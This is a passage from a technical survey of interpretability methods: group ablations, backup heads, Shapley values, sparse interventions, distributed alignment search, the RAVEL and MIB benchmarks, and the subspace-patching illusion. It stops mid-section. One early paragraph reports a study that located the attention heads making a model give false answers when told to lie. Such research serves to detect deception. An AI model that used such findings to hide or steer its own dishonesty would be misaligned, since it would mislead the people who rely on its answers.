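The effects of individual units don't necessarily add up, so researchers also intervene on groups of units. They rank the units, ablate or replace the top k together, and plot the effect against k. They then do the same with k random units for comparison, because disturbing enough of any network will change its output.

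Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, used this method to find the attention heads that make a model lie when told to. They ran the model with an instruction to be honest, but replaced the outputs of the top 1 to 30 heads with their averages from runs with an instruction to lie. Replacing a handful of heads produced most of the shift towards false answers, while replacing the same number of random heads produced almost none.

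Ranking heads by their individual effects can miss heads that matter only in combination. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) instead built sets of heads one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, prompts with different numbers of the symbols B and C, and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. They scored each set by how much of the shift disappeared when they zeroed the heads' outputs, and by how well they could recreate the shift by replacing those outputs with their averages from prompts with the opposite counts.

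Sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5–91.6% of the shift, compared with 2–7% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The number of heads needed depended on the order of the symbols. One head was enough when all the Bs came first, but twelve still fell short of the target when all the Cs came first. A count of the units behind a behaviour can therefore change with the inputs used to measure it. Ablating eight heads chosen only on these artificial symbol prompts also lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets.

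A cumulative curve can peak and then fall. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of the features that ranked high on both of their lists, the share of changed answers peaked at about 96 features and then fell, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Such a curve has no single point at which the set of features is complete.

### Backups and self-repair

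Single ablations miss the contributions of units that can replace each other. Suppose a network outputs 1 if unit A or unit B is active, and 0 otherwise, and both are active. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero, even though removing both changes the output to 0. A concentration index can't be computed from these scores, because each unit's share of the total would be zero divided by zero.

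Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, an early language model, when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model output "Mary" instead of "John". The right name's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

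Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed an attention layer, a later one seemed to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across many later layers in different models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

Gong and colleagues find backup heads by removing the known main heads and measuring how much each remaining head's ablation effect grows. This method identified the eight backups in GPT-2 small with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while ordinary single ablation scored 0.60. They also prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them. Their method only works if the researcher already knows the main units.

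Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on in response to damage. They found that many later units already push against the main neurons in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens as the main signal does. Over the normal range of doses, a later unit's contribution to the verdict is roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the main neurons carry no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative γ. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed. It would look like a dormant backup that had switched on, although its response to the main neurons never changed. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all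 with negative γ. This is good evidence for a simpler account of self-repair, but it covers only these two tasks.

In the straight-line account, an ablation measures a neuron's net effect on the output, including how later units respond to it. If a main neuron adds 4 to the output and a later unit responds by subtracting 1, removing the neuron lowers the output by 3. That correctly measures how much the output depends on the neuron but understates the neuron's direct contribution, which is 4.

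### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for interactions by testing each unit in many different combinations. Imagine starting with every unit switched off and adding them back in some order. A unit's contribution in that order is the change in performance when it is added. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

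Here R runs over the n! orderings of the n units, S is the set of units before unit i in R, and V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are active. In the backup example, whichever unit comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) list four properties that make these values attractive. The values add up to the total performance. Units that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a unit that never contributes gets zero. When two tasks are summed, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the separate tasks. No other method of assigning values to units has all four properties.

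The main drawback is the amount of computation, because n units have 2ⁿ combinations. Three units have only eight, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to divide an attention head's effect among its query, key and value channels, which determine where the head gets information from and what it copies. For larger numbers of units, researchers average over a random sample of orderings. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orderings for the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which took almost nine days on one GPU. Doing this for hundreds of thousands of neurons would be impractical.

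They also used Shapley values to measure how distributed a computation is. Their index is the normalized entropy of the squared values, which is higher when the computation is more distributed. They tested it on small networks that classify handwritten digits, some of them trained with regularization, a penalty on large weights. Regularization lowered the index, and ablations confirmed that it had concentrated the computation. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance if the network was regularized, but only to 50% if it wasn't. The digit 1 had the lowest index and 9 the highest, which fits the idea that more complex shapes need more neurons.

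The index also fell as the networks grew. That result is harder to interpret, because idle neurons alone lower normalized entropy. Squaring also hides that some neurons in the unregularized networks worsened the classification of certain digits.

A more basic problem is that Shapley values average over interactions between units without showing what those interactions were. The table compares three two-unit networks that each output 1 when both units are active.

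| Network | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both units are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |

All three networks have the same Shapley values, so any index computed from those values will also be the same. But removing one unit does no harm to the second network and disables the third. The three cases differ in the interaction column, which is the joint loss minus the two individual losses. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't be used to detect redundancy, and suggest analysing pairs of neurons as well. Someone who wants to disable a representation needs information about redundancy more than the Shapley values.

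### Few neurons, many sites

Interactions also matter when researchers look for a small set of neurons that can switch a behaviour on. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in three language models for 12 simple tasks, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital. Without examples in the prompt, the models usually failed to identify the task. The researchers compared activations on prompts with ten examples and with none, and used gradients to estimate which neurons would help most if shifted towards their ten-example values. They then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to shift and by how much, testing the whole set together.

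The joint adjustment mattered because an intervention in one layer changes the effect of an intervention in a later layer. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a network that multiplies two copies of its input x, giving x². Adding δ₁ before the copying step changes the output by 2xδ₁ + δ₁², and adding δ₂ to one of the copies changes it by xδ₂. Doing both changes the output by the sum of these plus δ₁δ₂, a term that appears only when the two interventions are combined.

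Shifting 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, raised average accuracy from 1–28% to 86–98%, depending on the model and the type of task. Choosing 64 neurons from the initial estimates and scaling them all equally gave only 53–74%. In Qwen3-8B, 4 to 32 neurons were often enough to switch on a task. Yet even very small sets were spread over several attention heads, and sets of 64 covered many heads in different layers. With fewer than 64 neurons, sets restricted to one layer did clearly worse.

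The spread over heads is a more reliable result than the number of neurons. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, which, like the residual stream, have no privileged basis. Rotating the basis within a head could change how many coordinates an intervention needs, but not which heads are involved.

Some of the neurons may also have little to do with a specific task or concept. In a second experiment, Ernst and colleagues steered a model's writing towards 150 concepts, using 256 neurons for each. They found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80% of the sets, which suggests that these neurons help with steering in general. For the 12 simple tasks, sets of 64 or more neurons worked even when all the neurons in a set came from one layer. A model can therefore have several sets of neurons that switch on the same task, and finding one of them doesn't show that the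 model normally uses it.

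## Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

A stricter test of what a network normally uses starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm it carries out. The researcher swaps the value of one of the algorithm's variables between two inputs, makes the matching swap inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) extends it to variables spread over many neurons by learning which directions in activation space to swap.

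### Making the same swap in two models

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate causal abstraction with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. The hypothesized algorithm, or high-level causal model, copies x₁ into a variable V₁ and x₂ into a variable V₂, then outputs "true" if both variables are true. The network has two hidden neurons:

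H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. But many algorithms give the right answers, so this accuracy doesn't show that the network has anything corresponding to V₁ and V₂.

Suppose a researcher thinks that H₁ plays the role of V₁. To test this, they choose a base input, such as (0, 1), and a source input, such as (1, 1). In the causal model, V₁ is false for the base and true for the source. Running the model on the base with V₁ taken from the source makes both variables true, so the output is "true". The same swap in the network combines H₁ from the source, 0.60, with H₂ from the base, 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Because the outputs differ, H₁ does not play the role of V₁.

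This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every possible swap. Real networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the two outputs agree / swaps tested

The example has 16 combinations of base and source, and H₁ fails only for the one above, so the IIA of H₁ is 15/16, or 0.94. The causal model predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 0.75. An IIA is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

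*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the hypothesis under test combines a causal model with an alignment that maps each variable in the model to part of the network. A low IIA can mean that either the causal model or the alignment is wrong. A high IIA supports the two together, but only for the kinds of swap that the researcher tried.

### Why swapping neurons can miss a variable

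In the example, the algorithm was right and the place was wrong, because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The arithmetic is simpler when the mix is equal. Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, in the hidden state

h = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Later layers can recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. A base input with a = 0 and b = 0 has the state (0, 0), and a source input with a = 1 and b = 0 has the state (0.71, 0.71). Swapping only the first neuron produces (0.71, 0), from which later layers recover a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The swap moves a only halfway to its source value and changes b, which was 0 in both inputs. Swapping only the second neuron also fails, giving a = 0.5 and b = −0.5.

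The variable a does have a place in this network, but that place is the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping the value along a direction means adding the difference between the source's value and the base's value:

h_new = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base) u

The dot products are the values along u, which are 1 for the source and 0 for the base. The new state is (0.71, 0.71), so a = 1 and b = 0, as intended.

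Swapping both neurons would also have worked here, but only because b was the same in both inputs. If the source has a = 1 and b = 1, its state is (1.41, 0), and swapping both neurons changes b as well as a. Swapping along u still gives a = 1 and b = 0. A good test therefore needs base and source inputs that differ in more than the variable being tested. In Geiger and colleagues' network, rotating the hidden state by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly, and the IIA rises to 1.

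The same thing happens in networks not designed to show it. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Each network saw some number of demonstration tokens and had to produce the same number of response tokens. The natural causal model keeps a count that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response. In one network with a 20-dimensional hidden state, two neurons visibly tracked this count, but swapping both was not enough to set it. The swap gave an IIA of only 0.399, and the errors followed no pattern, such as being off by one. A learned one-dimensional alignment in a network of the same size and type reached 0.826. The learned alignment had a slight advantage because it could stretch the space as well as rotate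 it, but the gap is large.

### How distributed alignment search works

DAS automates the search for directions such as u. It needs a network, a high-level causal model, a site, and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable. The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights can't change.
2. Run it on a base and a source, and multiply both activations at the site by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them without stretching them.
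3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Undo the rotation and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's output after its own swap. The cross-entropy loss is large when the network gives that answer a low probability.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.
7. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in fitting R.

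Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the k swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere:

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

With k = 1, it reduces to the formula for a single direction. When the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. The blocks are perpendicular because R is orthogonal, so swapping one block doesn't change the values in the others. Grant and colleagues also tried alignments without the orthogonality restriction, and some scored over 0.95 for two different counting programs, which made it harder to tell which program the network was using.

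Because the network is frozen, training R changes only which directions are swapped and can't give the network a new skill. But R is still fitted to produce the right output, by whatever route. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that a direction can succeed by activating a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A held-out test won't necessarily catch this.

The older alternative to DAS was a brute-force search over sets of neurons. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every set of 16 neurons in a 32-neuron layer would take about 600 million seconds (19 years), while DAS took 502 seconds. Brute force would also miss any variable that isn't aligned with neurons. But DAS doesn't determine which site to examine, so researchers usually fit a separate rotation for each layer and token position. The extension HyperDAS trains a second network to propose the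 site, and *PLOT* (2026) narrows the search by matching the effects of swaps in the causal model to the effects of swaps at many candidate sites at once.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a task psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z). The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers represented each object as a random vector and trained a three-layer network to perfect accuracy.

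They considered three causal models. The first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. The second has a variable only for whether w = x, and the third has a variable only for the identity of w. All three solve the task perfectly, so the network's answers can't distinguish them. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and a subspace size of 8, along with the best scores for two methods that swap neurons. Chance is about 0.5.

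| Causal model and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both relations, neurons closest to the DAS solution | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both relations, brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| First relation only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer perfectly matches the model with both relations, but only in a rotated basis. The brute-force search reached an IIA of 0.60, but it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, so other sets of neurons might score higher. Smaller subspaces came close to the full result, with an IIA of 0.88 at size 1 and 0.97 at size 2.

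These results are from the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs that Geiger and colleagues used to fit the rotation. Overfitting probably contributed little, because a 16-by-16 rotation has at most 256 adjustable numbers and they fitted it to 640,000 pairs.

The IIA falls to chance by layer 3, as one would expect if the network had already merged the two relations into a single answer, leaving no separate relation to swap. This result applies only to linear subspaces, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that the drop disappears with non-linear alignment maps.

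A perfect IIA also doesn't show what the subspace contains. A subspace that stored the objects w and x would pass the test for "w = x", because swapping both objects also swaps their relation. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues fitted a second rotation inside the "w = x" subspace to find a part that carried the identity of w. The IIA for that part was about 0.5, so the subspace seems to hold the relation and not the objects.

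The same check came out differently for BERT, an early language model, trained here to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word. For example, a sentence about someone in a taxi implies the same sentence about a car, and a negation in the sentences reverses the relation. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that matched a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split this subspace into parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97–0.98. BERT had stored the words themselves there, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The first result alone would suggest that BERT computes the relation earlier in the network than it does.

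Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the IIA. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose, because a large layer contains many random directions, some of which happen to have the desired effect. The same IIA is therefore weaker evidence in a large network than in a small one, unless the researcher runs a control.

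### Learning how many dimensions to swap

In standard DAS, the researcher chooses k, the number of dimensions. If DAS works with 8 dimensions, the variable might still need only one, and the researcher has to try smaller values to find out. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions together with the rotation.

Gradient descent can't adjust a whole number gradually, so Boundless DAS starts with a soft choice. Each rotated coordinate gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the source's value to mix into the base. For coordinate j, the mask is

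mask = sigmoid((j − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − j)/β)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The start and end are learnable boundaries, and β controls how sharp they are. With four coordinates, a start of 0 and an end of 2.5, the masks are (0.60, 0.55, 0.36, 0.18) when β = 1 and (1.00, 0.99, 0.01, 0.00) when β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues lower β during training and round the masks to 0 or 1 for the final test. In this example, rounding would leave a two-dimensional subspace.

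The size of the subspace is then a result of the experiment. A subspace that is too small transfers only part of the variable, and one that is too large also transfers other information, so both can lead to wrong outputs. But the learned size is only the one training happened to settle on, so it doesn't prove that a smaller subspace would fail.

### A price check in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes if a price fell between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

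| Causal model | What its variables represent | Best IIA | Typical IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

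The boundary models are 0.36–0.40 above their baselines, while the other two are only 0.10–0.12 above theirs. This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each bound separately. The best IIA can exceed the model's 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces a state that leads to a wrong answer with one that leads to the right answer.

The boundary variables appeared at more than one site. IIA was high around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price. It was much lower at the next few tokens, and high again in later layers at the final token, where the model gives its answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca works out the comparisons soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the final position. Removing a variable at only one of these sites might therefore leave it present at the other.

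Successful alignments used 5–10% of the space for each variable, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. That is a small share of the space, but many dimensions for a variable with two values, which could in principle fit along a single direction. The variable may occupy that many dimensions, but training may instead have stopped shrinking the subspace once the outputs were good enough, so the figure is best read as an upper estimate.

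The controls are more convincing than the IIA alone. At one of the best sites, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. Wu and colleagues also fitted Boundless DAS to an untrained model with the same architecture. Its IIA reached 0.69 at some positions, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. When they changed the task, the untrained model's IIA fell to zero.

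The alignments in the trained model persisted under such changes. A rotation fitted with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 had a best IIA of 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the best IIA only to 0.83, as did asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the alignment failed mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the model had presumably begun to compute which word to output. Even on questions that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was 0.71, and IIA was high at mostly the same sites.

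Researchers still use both versions of the method. In 2026, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* used Boundless DAS to study how models keep track of people's pronouns, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* used one-dimensional DAS to study syntax.

### Few dimensions can involve many neurons

DAS and Boundless DAS give the size of a subspace in dimensions, not neurons. As in the formality example, a one-dimensional subspace can lie along a single neuron or spread over all of them, and DAS with k = 1 could return either kind.

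To count neurons, one has to look at the weights of the learned directions. If the subspace has k perpendicular directions of length 1, neuron i's share of the subspace is

pᵢ = (u₁ᵢ² + u₂ᵢ² + … + u_kᵢ²)/k

where u₁ᵢ is neuron i's weight in the first direction, and so on. The shares sum to 1 and stay the same whichever perpendicular directions one uses to describe the subspace. The effective number of neurons is then 1/Σpᵢ², as before. At a site with 4,096 neurons, a one-dimensional subspace can score anywhere from 1 to 4,096. The score means little in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

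Geiger and colleagues found evidence that their variables were distributed in this sense. Most axes in their learned rotations pointed well away from single neurons. When they replaced the best rotation in the equality task with the closest alignment to individual neurons, IIA in layer 1 dropped from 1.00 to 0.73.

Dimension counts also apply to one site at a time, and some variables aren't stored at a single site. Grant and colleagues trained both recurrent networks and two-layer transformers on the counting task. To test whether the transformers kept a running count, they replaced the whole state at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. If the state held the count, the model's later output should follow the other sequence. They found instead that the transformers recomputed the answer at each step from all the earlier tokens. Looking for a small "count"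 subspace at the transformers' latest token would therefore have been a mistake, even though the recurrent networks had such a subspace.

### Which inputs the causal model explains

IIA is an average, and the failures it includes may not be random. In Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks, swaps worked less well for larger counts and for pairs whose counts were further apart. A program with a true integer variable would not show this pattern. The networks' variable behaved more like a position on a line, and later steps read it less reliably toward the far end. Grant and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the networks get less practice with larger counts, since a network that counts to 15 also passes through every smaller number.

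*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives a method for finding the inputs on which a causal model holds. After fitting a one-dimensional DAS alignment, it draws a graph with a point for each input and links two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions. The causal model is a good description for groups of densely linked inputs. The graph shows whether an IIA of 0.8 comes from a causal model that is perfect for most inputs and useless for the rest, or from one that is moderately unreliable everywhere. This matters for monitoring a variable, because a known set of exceptions is much easier to deal with than scattered failures.

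### Comparing methods on RAVEL

IIA tests only whether the output changes to match the source, so a swap that moves too much, such as replacing the whole state, will often score well. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that also rewards leaving other attributes unchanged. It covers five types of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes.

Suppose a method identifies a candidate feature for a city's continent. The test takes the feature's value from a text about Tokyo and inserts it while the model, Llama 2 7B, processes a prompt about Paris. If the question is which continent Paris is in, the answer should change to "Asia", and the Cause score is the share of cases where the answer changes as intended. If the question is which language people in Paris speak, the answer should still be "French", and the Iso score is the share of cases where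 the answer correctly stays the same. The final score is the average of the two.

Under this formula, if the model originally answered correctly, a swap that had no effect would score about 50%, with a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score near 1. Scores a little above 50% are therefore only slightly better than the score for a swap with no effect. In general, swapping more dimensions raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

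Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A neuron mask learns which individual coordinates to swap. Their probe is trained to find a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict. Standard DAS trains the rotation only to change the target attribute, and the multi-task DAS they introduced also trains it to preserve the others.

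Multi-task DAS did best, scoring 60.1% on entities it hadn't seen in training and 65.6% on new prompt templates, using about 4% of the dimensions. The gain came mainly from separating attributes. With standard DAS, swapping the subspace for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Methods trained on the results of swaps did better than PCA, sparse autoencoders and the probe, but they had an advantage because the benchmark tests the same kind of swap.

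All five supervised methods had difficulty changing a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude. The methods have different training objectives, so the most likely explanation is that the model represents the attributes in each pair together. Separation improved with depth. For the country attribute, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. These results cover only the last token of each entity's name in one model, so attributes that the model spreads over several tokens could look less separable than they are.

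### MIB and the 2025 shared task

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, applies the same approach to more tasks and models. One of its two tracks tests how well methods can find the variables of a given causal model inside a language model. The tasks include part of RAVEL, multiple-choice questions and two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the baseline scores and the results of a competition based on MIB.

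The table's RAVEL columns show scores from Huang and colleagues. Its MIB columns show each method's IIA at its best layer, from Arad and colleagues. In MIB, PCA and the sparse autoencoders supply the candidate features, and a learned mask determines which to swap. All figures are percentages.

| What the method swaps | RAVEL, new entities | RAVEL, new prompts | MIB, continent, Llama 3.1 | MIB, answer order, Llama 3.1 | MIB, carry, Llama 3.1 | MIB, carry, Gemma 2 |
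|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 | 62 | 68 | 45 | 35 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 74 | 74 | 56 | 44 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 | 72 | 65 | 55 | 44 |
| Probe subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 | 80 | 73 | 58 | 43 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 | 83 | 91 | 65 | 35 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 | – | – | – | – |

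DAS leads in most columns. It is 17 points ahead of the next method for the order of multiple-choice answers, but only 3 points ahead of the neuron mask for continents. For carrying in Gemma 2, it does no better than swapping the whole state, and three other methods beat it. Some rotation could pick out any set of neurons or principal components, so the kind of subspace DAS considers can't explain this failure. The training must have missed a better solution, generalized poorly or used the wrong number of dimensions. A low DAS score is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

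High scores can also be uninformative. For another multiple-choice variable, the answer token itself, whole-state patching reached 100% at its best layer in both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Matching this score with a subspace doesn't show that the variable is confined to that subspace. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that once whole-state patching gets every pair right, accuracy can't reveal whether a learned swap has an inflated effect.

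One team entered this track of the 2025 competition, with two variants of DAS that add non-linear functions. On the RAVEL tasks in Llama 3.1, both raised the average IIA across layers by 8 to 12 points. For example, the simpler variant scored 84% on continents, compared with 75% for standard DAS. On addition, the simpler variant scored 53% and standard DAS scored 54%. The gains on multiple-choice questions were mostly small. Arad and colleagues warn that expressive non-linear methods can locate features that aren't in the model, much as a powerful probe can memorize its labels. They call for more controls to check that such a method has isolated a variable the model contains, rather than learned to compute that variable on its own.

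## The subspace-patching illusion and the reply to it

DAS counts a direction as a success if swapping values along it makes the network's output follow the causal model, whichever pathway carries the effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that some of these swaps work by switching on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion because a variable appears to be represented at a site that plays no part in the task. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that this is not an illusion. The two groups agree on the algebra and the main measurements but disagree about what a successful swap shows.

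### How a swap can open a new pathway

Swapping the value along a direction changes the output only if the base and the source differ along that direction and later parts of the network respond to the change. A direction that the network uses for the variable has both properties. But a direction that combines two unrelated directions can also have both, getting one from each.

One of these is a causally disconnected direction, d, along which no change affects the output. The other is a dormant direction, r, which keeps nearly the same value on all normal inputs but would affect the output if something moved it. Suppose that d and r are perpendicular and have length 1, and mix them equally to get v = (d + r)/√2. If the source exceeds the base by δ along d and equals it along r, their difference along v is δ/√2. The swap therefore changes the activation by

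(δ/√2) v = (δ/2) d + (δ/2) r

The change along d has no effect, but the change along r moves the activation to a value that normal inputs don't produce, and later layers respond to it. Swapping along either direction alone would do nothing, because later layers don't use d and the two inputs have the same value along r. In a mixture at angle α, the change along r is δ sin α cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees, so training that rewards a larger effect will favour equal parts of d and r.

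Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has one input, three hidden neurons and one output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so an input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 has an output weight of 2 but is always zero. Neuron 3 carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

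| What is swapped | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the state. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap produces the source's output for any pair of inputs. Judged by the output alone, patching this direction works as well as patching neuron 3, even though it leaves neuron 3 at the base value of 1.

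Swapping the whole plane of neurons 1 and 2 has no effect because it sets neuron 1 to its source value and leaves neuron 2 at zero. Swapping one direction within that plane, however, converts variation in neuron 1 into a change in neuron 2, which produces the full effect.

### A direction in a layer that GPT-2 barely uses

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the task from the self-repair experiments. Given a prompt in which Mary and John went somewhere and John gave something away, the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped the attention heads involved. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause and write this to the residual stream at the last token. Name-mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy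 it to the output.

The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the earlier analysis had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in the activations of that MLP's hidden neurons, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They computed a third direction without DAS, the gradient of the name movers' attention, along which a small change to the residual stream shifts attention most strongly from one name to the other.

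They tested each direction on pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that DAS hadn't seen in training. The main measure was the share of the logit difference that a swap removed:

reduction = 1 − (logit difference after the swap / logit difference before it)

The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and it averages about 3.3 on this task. A reduction of 0% means the swap left the difference unchanged, 100% means the two logits are now equal, and anything higher means the wrong name's logit is now larger. A negative value means the swap increased the difference in favor of the right name. Makelov and colleagues also counted how often the swap flipped the answer.

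### The null-space test

The MLP's hidden neurons affect the rest of the network only through an output matrix, which turns their 3,072 activations into 768 numbers to add to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. Every direction in the null space is causally disconnected, meaning that changing the activations along it doesn't change the MLP's output. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the row space.

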